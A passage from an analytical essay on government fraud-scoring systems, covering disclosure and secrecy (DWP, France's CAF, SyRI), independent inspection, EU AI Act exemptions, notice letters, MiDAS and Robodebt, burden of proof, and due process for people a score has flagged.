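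### Whose interests secrecy serves

An operator may be right that publication would help cheats, but it also has other reasons to prefer secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the public as a principal and the agencies and companies that design and run scoring systems as its agents. In economics, a principal relies on an agent that has its own interests and knows more about the work, as a house owner relies on a builder. Secrecy can stop people from gaming the system, but it can also hide bias, waste or a badly designed model. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that nobody should accept an operator's claims about gaming at face value, and that operators shouldn't decide alone what to publish.

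Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as strategic behaviour that wins people results they don't deserve. By this definition, a claimant who knows the rule and switches to an older bank account to avoid an unjustified flag isn't gaming. Cofone and Strandburg also cite Wang and colleagues (2022), who found that publishing a machine-learning model can improve its predictions even if gaming takes little effort.

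They propose starting with the system's errors, which they say operators can disclose without any risk of gaming. If the errors fall much more heavily on some groups, or are mostly of one kind, the law should require the operator to disclose more unless it can justify keeping the rest secret. They say operators can ordinarily disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices too. This seems right for most screening systems. A claimant can't change what the model is built to predict, which old cases it was trained on or whether it is a decision tree. A cheat who knows all three still doesn't know which detail of the claim to alter, unless the description of the data lists the variables.

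Their test for lopsided errors needs care in fraud screening. The system that flags 8,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people misses only 2,000 cheats, so it makes about 25 false alarms for every missed cheat. But it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people and misses 20 percent of cheats, so the imbalance reverses when errors are measured as rates. When few people cheat, almost any system would look suspicious if judged by the number of errors. It might be better to require more disclosure when the hit rate is too low to justify the operator's response. In the earlier table of steps, for example, a hit rate of 5 percent would justify asking for a document.

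Publishing error figures also carries some risk. If people believe an agency catches 40 percent of cheats and the penalty is £4,000, the expected penalty is £1,600. If the agency then reveals that it catches only 15 percent, the expected penalty falls to £600, and some people who were afraid to cheat may start. This is a fairly weak objection, because governments already publish estimates of undetected fraud, and an agency shouldn't rely on the public overestimating how much it catches. A worried agency could publish the share of flagged people who had cheated and the number who were innocent, and give the share of fraud caught only to an inspector.

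### Seventeen withheld fields

DWP wrote only "Withheld under FOI Act - S31" in 17 fields of the British government's standard public record for its Universal Credit advances model. Section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act protects information whose release would be likely to harm law enforcement, including the prevention and detection of crime. An authority that relies on it must normally weigh the public interest in release. DWP doesn't explain in the record how it did this, or what harm it expects from releasing each field.

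The names of the fields allow a rough guess at how useful the contents would be to a cheat.

| What DWP withheld | Fields | Likely use to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and version | 2 | None |
| System and model architecture | 2 | Very little |
| How often and how widely DWP uses the model | 1 | A rough idea of the chance of being caught |
| Datasets and description of the development data | 2 | Possibly a lot, if they list the variables |
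| Type, quantity, completeness, cleaning and collection of the data | 5 | Little, unless there is a gap to exploit |
| How DWP processes live data | 1 | Some |
| Access to the data and where DWP stores it | 2 | Useful to a hacker, not to a claimant |
| Agreements to share data with other bodies | 2 | Some, because they show which records DWP can check |

DWP could probably complete the first two rows tomorrow. Withholding the name is particularly odd, since DWP calls the system the "UC Advances model" a few lines higher up. Outsiders could tell from the number of old cases in the training data whether DWP had enough examples to train a reliable model, and it's hard to see how a claimant could exploit that number.

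DWP may have a real reason to hide how widely it uses the model. If it revealed the share of requests the model flags, anybody could multiply that share by the published lift of about 3 to estimate how much of the fraud the model catches. But the public would also learn from it how many people the model affects. DWP could publish the share as a range.

DWP discloses some of what Cofone and Strandburg ask for, such as what the model predicts, what type of model it is and how flag rates differ between groups. It also has a good argument for keeping the variables secret, because the model uses data from the new claim, much of which the claimant has just typed in.

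### A French model in the open

France's family-benefits fund used to make the same argument. The organisations now suing it asked for its code several years ago, and the fund released parts of older versions after the matter went to France's commission on access to government documents. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* includes the source code for the two versions used between 2010 and 2018. The fund refused to hand over the version that replaced them, arguing that fraudsters could identify the targeting criteria and build false files around them, according to a memo by the trade union CGT Finances.

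In October 2024, 15 organisations took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They had asked the fund's director to withdraw the scoring system, and his failure to answer legally counted as a refusal. Amnesty International (2024) published the complaint against that refusal in English.

On 15 January 2026 the fund published its new model, including an explanatory note, every variable and coefficient, and four programs of source code. Its ethics working group had recommended this, partly to limit suspicion, in minutes released by CNAF (2025). Caf says it chose logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each variable, because people can understand it.

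Five days later, according to the claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the fund filed a brief defending the secrecy of the version at issue in the court case, without mentioning that it had just published the next one. The fund may see it differently. Still, it is hard to see what keeping the old version secret could protect, since the fund had stopped using it and anyone hoping to guess the new model from it could now read the new model instead. The fund might reasonably worry about setting a precedent for other systems. On 28 January La Quadrature du Net asked for the old version again.

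Publication quickly made scrutiny easier. By 30 January Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh had gone through the model variable by variable and listed the ones that raise a household's score, as evidence of discrimination. He also found details in the code that the explanatory note leaves out. For example, the model raises the score of a household with a child who is a student, but only the code shows that the child must be over 16.

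Whether publication helps cheats is easier to judge by going through some of the variables.

| Detail of the household | Effect on the odds of a large, long overpayment | How to lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | Multiplies them by 2.6 to 2.7 | Claim less benefit |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | Multiplies them by 0.4 to 0.5 | Declare more income and lose benefit |
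| A child over 19 | Multiplies them by 1.5 to 2.1 | Take the child off the claim |
| A recent change in self-employed work | Multiplies them by 1.8 | Don't declare the change |
| Repeatedly lowering pre-filled income by over €150 a month | Multiplies them by 2.9 | Lower it by less than €150 |

The first three are expensive to fake, because a household can improve its score only by giving up money. The fourth is a problem because someone who starts driving for a delivery app and reports it gets a higher risk score than someone who doesn't report it, and now everybody can see that. For a household whose risk was 11 percent, reporting the change raises it to about 18 percent. This gives people who were already undecided about declaring the work another reason not to.

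The last variable allows a milder kind of gaming. A cheat who knows about the €150 limit can lower the pre-filled income by €140 a month. That hides at most €3,360 over two years, whereas a cheat who didn't know the limit might have hidden much more. Publishing the limit lets small-scale cheating through but also discourages larger fraud.

According to Caf's note, the minimum time between two checks on the same household would rise from 12 or 18 months to 24 months in March 2026. This may be more useful to someone committing fraud than any coefficient, because a household that has just been checked can expect no further check for two years. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because checks normally look back two years, and further if staff suspect fraud.

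The French fund also has defences besides its model. Local offices carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 92 percent of them were automatic corrections made by comparing records with other bodies, such as the employment service. Nobody can avoid those corrections by adjusting a score. A separate national service investigates serious fraud and accounts for 30 percent of the fraud the fund detects. But a thief who sends DWP a false request for an advance may need to get past only a few controls, one of which is the model. The French example therefore doesn't prove that DWP could safely publish its variables.

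The fund will be able to measure gaming through its 6,000 random checks a year, which should include roughly 1,000 households with large, long overpayments. If cheats adapt, more of those households will have low scores each year. Automatic income declarations are also changing the pattern of errors, which will make the effect of gaming harder to isolate. Freezing the model for several years gives cheats time to learn it, which is another reason to retrain it more often.

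No ruling in the court case has been publicly reported. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) counts 25 organisations on the claimants' side, up from 15. It said in January that the written phase would end that month and that a hearing was expected in the spring. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to send questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which would probably add more than a year. They have also asked the judges to examine the new model if the court finds nothing wrong with the original refusal.

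Such cases are rare, and *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), an empirical study of the French right to information about algorithms, calls this one exceptional.

### Who could look instead

There are options between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. Cofone and Strandburg recommend deciding what to disclose separately for each audience, because a claimant, a journalist and a competitor would use the same information differently. For a screening system, those decisions could look like this.

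| Who | What they see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, type of model, outline of the training data, numbers flagged, hit rates by group | Judge whether the system is worth having |
| An independent inspector | Everything, including code, threshold and individual cases | Test the system and publish the results |
| A court | Whatever the case depends on, in private if necessary | Decide whether the system is lawful |
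| The flagged person | The facts about them that need an answer | Correct a mistake |

The last row is often the weakest in practice. The Défenseur des droits (2026), the French ombudsman, found that some branches of French social security had told people about their algorithms late or incompletely.

Secrecy contributed to the court defeat of SyRI, a Dutch government system for finding benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. Public bodies pooled their records on the residents of a chosen neighbourhood, and the system picked out people worth investigating. The government refused to reveal the risk indicators because people might adjust their behaviour, and it didn't give the judges enough information to check its account of the system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The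 government did not appeal.

The judges accepted that the government had good reason to fight fraud and could use new technology to do so. Their main objection was that nobody could verify how SyRI worked. The court had no way to confirm the government's claim that the system didn't teach itself new patterns. It also couldn't rule out discrimination, and the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The judges left open whether other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy. The government might have won if it had shown the model to an independent body with the expertise to test it.

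Britain has tried something like this with the advances model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein who stayed in the country after Brexit, had heard concerns that the model discriminated by nationality. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes discussions with DWP and a visit to its premises, where officials shared classified information. The IMA closed the case in August 2026 with no further action. It was assured that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model, and that the people it protects face no greater risk of disadvantage.

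The first assurance is useful, and outsiders could hardly have got it any other way, but the second doesn't follow from it. The Dutch student-grant system didn't use origin either, and it still sent investigators mostly to students from migrant families. DWP's own figures show that the model flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. EU citizens may do better than other non-UK nationals, and the IMA may have seen figures that prove it, but it doesn't publish any. The IMA doesn't mention running tests of its own, and it relied partly on DWP's fairness assessment and on the existence of the public record with the 17 withheld fields.

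To judge whether a gap is justified, an inspector should compare people with similar scores. With 300 reviewed requests from each group, an inspector could barely distinguish a hit rate of 15 percent from one of 9 percent. This would require access to individual cases, someone with statistical training, and probably a few weeks instead of a visit. The inspector could then publish the two hit rates without disclosing anything about the variables.

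The US Treasury's auditors already work much like this. In their report on the IRS's identity theft filters, they blacked out the feature of tax returns that caused one surge in the number selected, but still published how many of those returns were legitimate, which matters more to the public. The IMA could have given its conclusions in the same form.

An inspector also needs to be independent of the officials it inspects. Officials choose what to show on a visit, and a regulator that depends on their cooperation may not want to embarrass them. The inspector should choose which cases to examine and have a legal right to the data. It should also return after the operator retrains the model, because a finding about one version may not be true of the next.

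### Laws that exempt these systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must document it, keep logs, check the data for bias and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use one must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the start of these duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

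Several kinds of screening system escape the high-risk rules. The list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. A recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read the law, adds that systems used under EU law to detect fraud in financial services shouldn't count as high-risk. Another recital excludes from the law enforcement heading systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings. It also excludes systems that financial intelligence units, the bodies that receive banks' reports of suspicious customers, use for administrative analysis under money-laundering law. No other heading clearly covers tax audits, so a model that picks taxpayers to investigate could fall outside the high-risk rules completely.

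The list does include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. DWP's model would probably qualify if Britain were still in the EU. The French model is a less certain case because it only selects files for checking. The Act exempts some systems that merely prepare a human decision, but not those that profile individuals, as the French model does. The fund could still argue that choosing whom to check isn't assessing entitlement, and that the list therefore doesn't cover its model.

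The risk that criminals will game fraud filters doesn't justify exempting banks from the AI Act's high-risk duties, because most of those duties require operators to keep records and show them to the authorities, not to cheats. The best argument for the exemption is that banks have to change their filters quickly as criminals change their methods, and that financial regulators already supervise the banks. The Act handles secrecy more neatly for police systems that do count as high-risk, by registering them in a secure part of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open.

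Data protection law has similar gaps. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU countries limit people's rights, including the right to see their own data, when this is necessary and proportionate to prevent crime or protect important financial interests such as tax and social security. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exemption for systems that government departments or councils use to give people risk classifications in order to collect tax or detect false claims on public money. The person can lose the right to know about the classification and to get a copy of it, as far as this is needed for the system to work effectively.

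An operator can rely on that exemption only where disclosure would stop the system from working, so it shouldn't cover the model's name or a mistaken address. The exemption restricts the flagged person's rights but leaves the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, free to demand information from the operator. But a regulator with thousands of other organisations to supervise may never ask, and the person who would have complained doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Lawmakers who accept the argument about gaming could make up for that by requiring an inspection every year or two wherever an operator uses the exemption. The EU could do the same for tax and bank fraud systems by adding them to the secure part of its database.

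## Telling the flagged person and deciding who must prove what

An inspector can find out whether a model treats groups fairly, but usually can't tell why one person's record looks odd. The flagged person can often explain it. If payroll data shows that a bakery paid someone £1,140 in a month when they were claiming benefits, they may know at once that it was back pay for work they did before the claim. The operator will learn this only if it mentions the bakery, because someone who gets a letter about "irregularities" won't know what to explain.

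### What a clear letter is worth

In the earlier example, a system flags 8,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people. If the operator sends them all a clear letter, perhaps 90 percent of the honest people can answer it satisfactorily, along with 10 percent of the cheats, who send forged papers. That leaves 12,150 people without a good answer, and 59 percent of them are cheats. If the letter is so vague that only half of the honest people work out what to send, 31,950 people are left, and 23 percent of them are cheats.

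So not answering is fairly strong evidence after a clear letter and weak evidence after a vague one. Even after the clear letter, 41 percent of the penalties would fall on honest people if the operator penalised everyone who didn't answer.

A usable notice needs five things. The last column of the table describes the questionnaire Michigan sent to people flagged by MiDAS, its unemployment fraud system.

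| What the person needs | Example | Michigan's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| The allegation | We think you worked while claiming in March | "A question of eligibility and/or qualification" |
| The data behind it | A bakery reported paying you £1,140 that month | Nothing |
| How to answer | Send a payslip or bank statement, or phone us if you have neither | Multiple-choice answers, with the option of adding a statement |
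| The time allowed | 30 days, and longer if you ask | 10 days online, 14 by post |
| What happens meanwhile, and after no reply | We will keep paying you, and will ask the bakery if we don't hear from you | A decision "based on available information" |

A letter like this gives little help to a cheat, who already knows about the bakery job and learns only that the agency can see payroll records. But if an agency is investigating a gang with a shared bank account, a letter to one member warns the others, so the agency may need to wait before sending it. It could still briefly hold back the suspicious payment, but it shouldn't impose a penalty until the person has had a chance to answer.

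What happens to the flagged person while the case is open can matter more than the rest of the letter. *The Shakedown State* (2022), an article by the American privacy group EPIC, recounts how California's unemployment agency hired a company to review 10 million claims in December 2020. The company's software flagged 1.1 million, and the agency stopped paying those claims without notice. At least 600,000 of them were legitimate.

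### Michigan's questionnaires

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. The system looked for mismatches between employers' records and people's claims, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the state's rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake wasn't deliberate. MiDAS had no way to judge intent. After a finding of fraud, it billed the claimant for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

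In an earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gave the example of a yes-or-no question asking claimants whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits they weren't entitled to. A claimant who had made a mistake and didn't read the question carefully could easily tick the wrong box.

CSG, a consultancy the agency had hired, had recommended telling claimants that the inquiry was about fraud, how much money was at stake and that they had to reply. It also advised having an examiner review the computer's recommendations. But CSG had also suggested removing answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment was a mistake. The agency's new form left out the warnings and even the facts that its old form had included.

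Three claimants' cases show the effects. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits almost a year before the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer, and in 2015 the agency demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of its emails. The agency reversed its finding in 2017. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an address she had left. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. Her $9,355 overpayment became a debt of about $32,700. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it declared its own finding void and returned the money.

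The 93 percent error rate usually cited for MiDAS seems to come from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases, reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). A federal appeals court attributed the figure to the state's Auditor General, but the claimants' lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count, covering fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

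| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer raised the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

With an error rate of 85 percent, automatic fines would make sense only if sparing a cheat were nearly six times as bad as wrongly fining an honest person, instead of 13 times, which is still hard to believe. The investigators did better than the computer but not well, perhaps because staff deciding cases had to follow the same rules, including the rule about silence.

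Only another 4,955 cases, about 1 in 14, had gone to appeal. Any official who took the low appeal rate as a sign that the findings were right would have been badly mistaken.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to cheat. So MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than the 85 percent suggests. Its main mistake was treating unintentional overpayments as fraud. The state said it was refunding $20.8 million.

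### What the courts decided about MiDAS

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit, and the agreement made its later reforms binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan then passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer.

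In 2021 the judge in Cahoo's case, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, held that the questionnaires fell far short of what the US Constitution requires, because claimants couldn't tell what they were accused of doing. The judge also noted that the state could have fixed this cheaply by adding a basic reason to its template. The later notices explained the overpayment but not why the agency thought it was deliberate, and the judge thought they came too late.

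An appeals court overturned part of this ruling in 2023. The judgment, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, gave two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices were unconstitutional. The four remaining claimants hadn't lost any current payments, had received notices with 30 days to protest, and had several levels of appeal. No earlier case had clearly established that such notice and appeals were inadequate. The appeals ruling therefore doesn't approve the notices, but it makes individual officials difficult to sue over a new kind of system.

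Suing the state itself worked better. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state when it takes their property without due process. The state had argued that the normal appeal route was enough. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of the $20 million settlement, more than eight years after the agency took Bauserman's refund.

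### Robodebt's average fortnight

MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly over time. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2019) alleged that this led the system to automatically treat people as having committed fraud if they reported no income for one week in a quarter when they had earned something. Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale.

From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government compared the yearly incomes in tax records with what people on benefits had reported each fortnight. It divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. It then sent letters telling people to explain the difference or repay the money. EPIC says nearly a million people received these notices, about income going back as far as 2010.

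Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed no benefits, then had no income for the other 13 fortnights and claimed benefits. Say the full benefit is A$530 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) She reported everything correctly and was entitled to the full A$530. Averaged over the year, her A$26,000 income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$80. The scheme would therefore have calculated an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owed nothing.

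Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, the royal commission's expert witness, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to suffer because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

To clear herself, the student would have to find payslips from years ago, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The government could have asked the employer or the bank. The government also had no evidence of wrongdoing, because any change in income during the year produces a difference. Internal legal advice was apparently based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The royal commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

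In 2017 Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal for social security appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging didn't prove a debt and that people didn't have to disprove one. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people who got the same kind of letter never learned about the rulings. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

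The royal commission reported in July 2023. It found, among other things, that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese's statement as prime minister, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

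Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would have helped the student. The commission recommended that staff not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. Where the government automates decisions, it recommended that people have a clear way to ask for a review, that websites explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level decisions. The commission referred six people to the anti-corruption authorities, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on the resulting investigation.

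According to EPIC, the government promised to repay the equivalent of US$525.5 million and cancelled another US$1.25 billion of debts. It also agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. After evidence from the royal commission led the claimants to seek more, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

### Who should have to prove it

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In both scandals the agency put this burden on the person it had flagged. Parents in the Dutch childcare scandal also had to prove their innocence, although, as Gilman recounts, they couldn't find out which evidence was missing.

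There is a reasonable argument for asking flagged people to prove some things. A claimant can usually get their own bank statement in a few minutes, while the agency may need legal powers and several weeks to get it. Someone applying for a benefit normally has to show that they qualify, and it would be odd if a fraud flag lowered that requirement.

But a duty to hand over evidence shouldn't mean that people lose the case when the evidence no longer exists. An agency that wants money back after several years should have to prove the debt, because honest people throw away payslips and the agency chose when to ask. An agency that alleges fraud should also have to prove intent, since an innocent person has no document showing that they didn't mean to mislead anyone. That rule would have protected most of the people Michigan later cleared.

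Keeping the burden of proof on the agency often costs little. In the example above, 12,150 people had no good answer to a clear letter. Penalising all of them would punish 4,950 honest people. Suppose the agency phoned the employers first, and the calls produced proof against 80 percent of the cheats and wrongly seemed to confirm the allegation against 2 percent of the honest people. It would then penalise 5,760 cheats and 99 honest people. At half an hour per case and £25 an hour, the calls would cost about £150,000, or £31 for each honest person spared. The agency would let off 1,440 cheats whom it could have punished by relying on silence, but it could still refuse to pay them any more until they answered.

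### How much procedure a person is due

American courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much protection somebody needs before the government takes their property. A court weighs the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the current procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

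In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefit without first holding a hearing, partly because such decisions usually rest on medical reports. But the agency had sent him its provisional conclusion with reasons and given him a chance to respond. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before the government cut off welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

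The test works reasonably well for screening systems. Suppose a hearing costs £300 and always reaches the right answer. After a clear letter, hearings for the 12,150 people without a good answer would cost £3.6 million, or about £740 for each honest person they protect. That looks worthwhile before a £4,000 penalty but not before a one-day delay. After a vague letter, the agency would need 31,950 hearings, costing £9.6 million. A clearer letter reduces both mistakes and the total cost of hearings.

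A weakness of *Mathews* is that the court has to estimate the risk of error, which an operator won't know if it has never checked its refusals. The constitutional right to due process also generally binds only governments, so a driver suspended by an American ride-hailing company would have to rely on the contract or on other laws.

### When the score itself is the accusation

An honest claimant can usually answer a fraud allegation without seeing the model, because the dispute is about a fact, such as whether they worked at a bakery. But sometimes the score is the only reason for the decision.

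The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and used the ratings in decisions about firing them. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their own scores. A data-entry mistake or a bug could have led to a teacher being fired. Correcting one teacher's score could change the others, and the district gave this as a reason for not correcting mistakes promptly.

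The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that the company could keep its secret, but that a public body that can't make a serious decision fairly with a secret score should stop using the score that way. The district settled before a final judgment, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers couldn't verify them. This is a good rule for penalties based on fraud scores because the operator can either disclose how the score works or find other evidence, and a benefit agency can usually find other evidence.

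The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR gives people subject to this kind of decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain, in a form she could understand, how it had actually used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

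Austrian law generally barred access that would reveal a trade secret. The court rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

Explaining what would have changed a credit score helps a customer who can pay off a debt, but the same kind of explanation for a fraud score could show a gang how to avoid a flag on its next claims. The procedure for trade secrets is more useful for fraud scores, since the regulator could check the explanation without passing all of it on, but it depends on regulators having time to look at individual cases. The right to an explanation also applies mainly to automated decisions, so an operator whose staff actually review each alert may fall outside it, and EU countries can restrict it to prevent crime.

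### Accusations that rest on secrets

Courts have dealt with secret evidence for much longer in terrorism cases. Britain introduced *special advocates* in 1997 for immigration cases that involve national security. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue on the person's behalf in closed hearings. After seeing it, they generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. This is a serious problem, because an advocate may read that the person was in Leeds on 4 May and be unable to ask them where they really were.

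In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that special advocates could help foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial on suspicion of terrorism, but only if the detainees knew enough about the allegations to instruct the advocates effectively. Some did, because the government had told them about particular meetings, with dates, places and names. Two others did not. The government had disclosed that large sums had passed through one man's bank account and that the other had helped to raise money through fraud, but it kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism, so the men could hardly dispute that link.

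Four months later the House of Lords applied this reasoning in *AF (No 3)*, a case about three men under control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. The judges held that each man had to receive a *gist*, a summary of the secret case detailed enough for him to answer it. General assertions weren't enough if the decisive evidence stayed secret, however convincing that evidence was. The government then had to disclose more or drop orders, and it dropped some of them. Lord Hoffmann thought the European decision was wrong and could destroy the control order system, and he agreed with the result only because he thought Britain had to follow the European court.

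English courts don't require a gist in every case. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who sued for discrimination after losing his security clearance wasn't automatically entitled to one. But the Court of Appeal later required one when the government restricted an Iranian bank's access to the British financial system. Nobody has settled whether a benefit penalty or a frozen account would require one, though both are closer to the bank's case because the state is using secret evidence to take something away.

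### The passenger-data ruling

A 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, case C-817/19, dealt with both screening and secrecy. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to police units, which compare it with databases and with preset criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the law. The court upheld it but interpreted it narrowly.

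The judges were worried about false alarms. They noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff reviewed the people the automated checks had flagged and found that at least five in six were wrong matches. The rest were people staff hadn't cleared, who weren't necessarily terrorists.

The court required staff to review each match individually before the authorities took action. The criteria must not discriminate, and must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. To meet this last requirement, HMRC would have had to count a current British job in a parent's favour before sending a letter based on its travel checks.

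The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if such a system is opaque, staff might be unable to work out why it flagged somebody, which would make their review pointless and could deprive the person of an effective challenge in court. The ruling is narrower than a ban on machine learning, because a model that people train on old cases, then test, approve and freeze, doesn't change itself. The concern about opacity could still apply to such a model.

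The court ruled that while the authorities are dealing with the case, the person needn't see the criteria or the program, but must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them, and so must the person, except where state security is at risk.

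### What fraud screening could borrow

The gist is the easiest of these safeguards to copy, and agencies should provide one before every penalty. The evidence in a benefit case is mostly the person's own records, so a gist is often just a clear letter. The agency must drop cases where it can't reveal enough, such as when the details would identify a neighbour who reported the claimant. If 1 percent of the 12,150 cases were like this and each involved an advance of £570, dropping them would cost about £70,000. The agency could also keep looking for evidence that it can reveal.

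Special advocates are too expensive for ordinary cases. If each cost £10,000, advocates for all 12,150 people would cost about £120 million, much more than the amount lost to fraud. It would make more sense to appoint one for the whole system. For perhaps £100,000 a year, or less than £2 per flagged person, a lawyer and a statistician could examine the system as an inspector would, then argue before a judge or regulator that a certain kind of alert is unreliable. They wouldn't know any particular claimant's story, so this could only supplement the gist.

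Judges should have the access that the passenger-data ruling requires. An operator would have to keep the version of the model that flagged each person, the data it used and the threshold at the time. Storing these records costs little, and without them an operator that changes its filters every week can't later show a court what happened. Giving the flagged person the same access in court is riskier, since a gang could bring a case to learn the criteria. A court could reduce that risk by limiting who may see the criteria. If the agency doesn't rely on the score as evidence, the person needs the criteria much less.

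The limit on self-learning systems would burden some operators more than others. A benefit agency that retrains its model once a year could easily have somebody approve each version. A card company may need to respond to a new kind of theft within hours, and a person could approve only a small part of the changes. I would be reluctant to impose the limit on a card company for declined payments that the customer can approve by text message a minute later, but less reluctant for account closures.

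## Relying on a score before a court or tribunal

If an agency accuses a claimant of working because a neighbour saw him, his lawyer can ask the neighbour whether she was close enough to recognise him, whether it could have been another day, and whether the two of them have quarrelled. No one can question a fraud score this way, and the official who presents it may know only the number that appeared on a screen.

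The hearsay rule excludes many statements made outside court because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made them. American courts generally apply the rule only to statements by people, so it generally doesn't exclude a computer's output.

### How a machine can mislead a court

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth compared the failings of human witnesses with the ways a machine's output can go wrong. Her comparison applies to fraud screening roughly as follows.

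| Human witness | Machine | Fraud-screening example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Somebody designed it to mislead, or it learned a misleading pattern | A vendor sets the system to flag enough people to justify its fee | The source code, or a chance to run the system |
| Sees or remembers badly | Somebody entered wrong data, or a fault lost some | The payroll record belongs to someone else | The data entered, fault logs |
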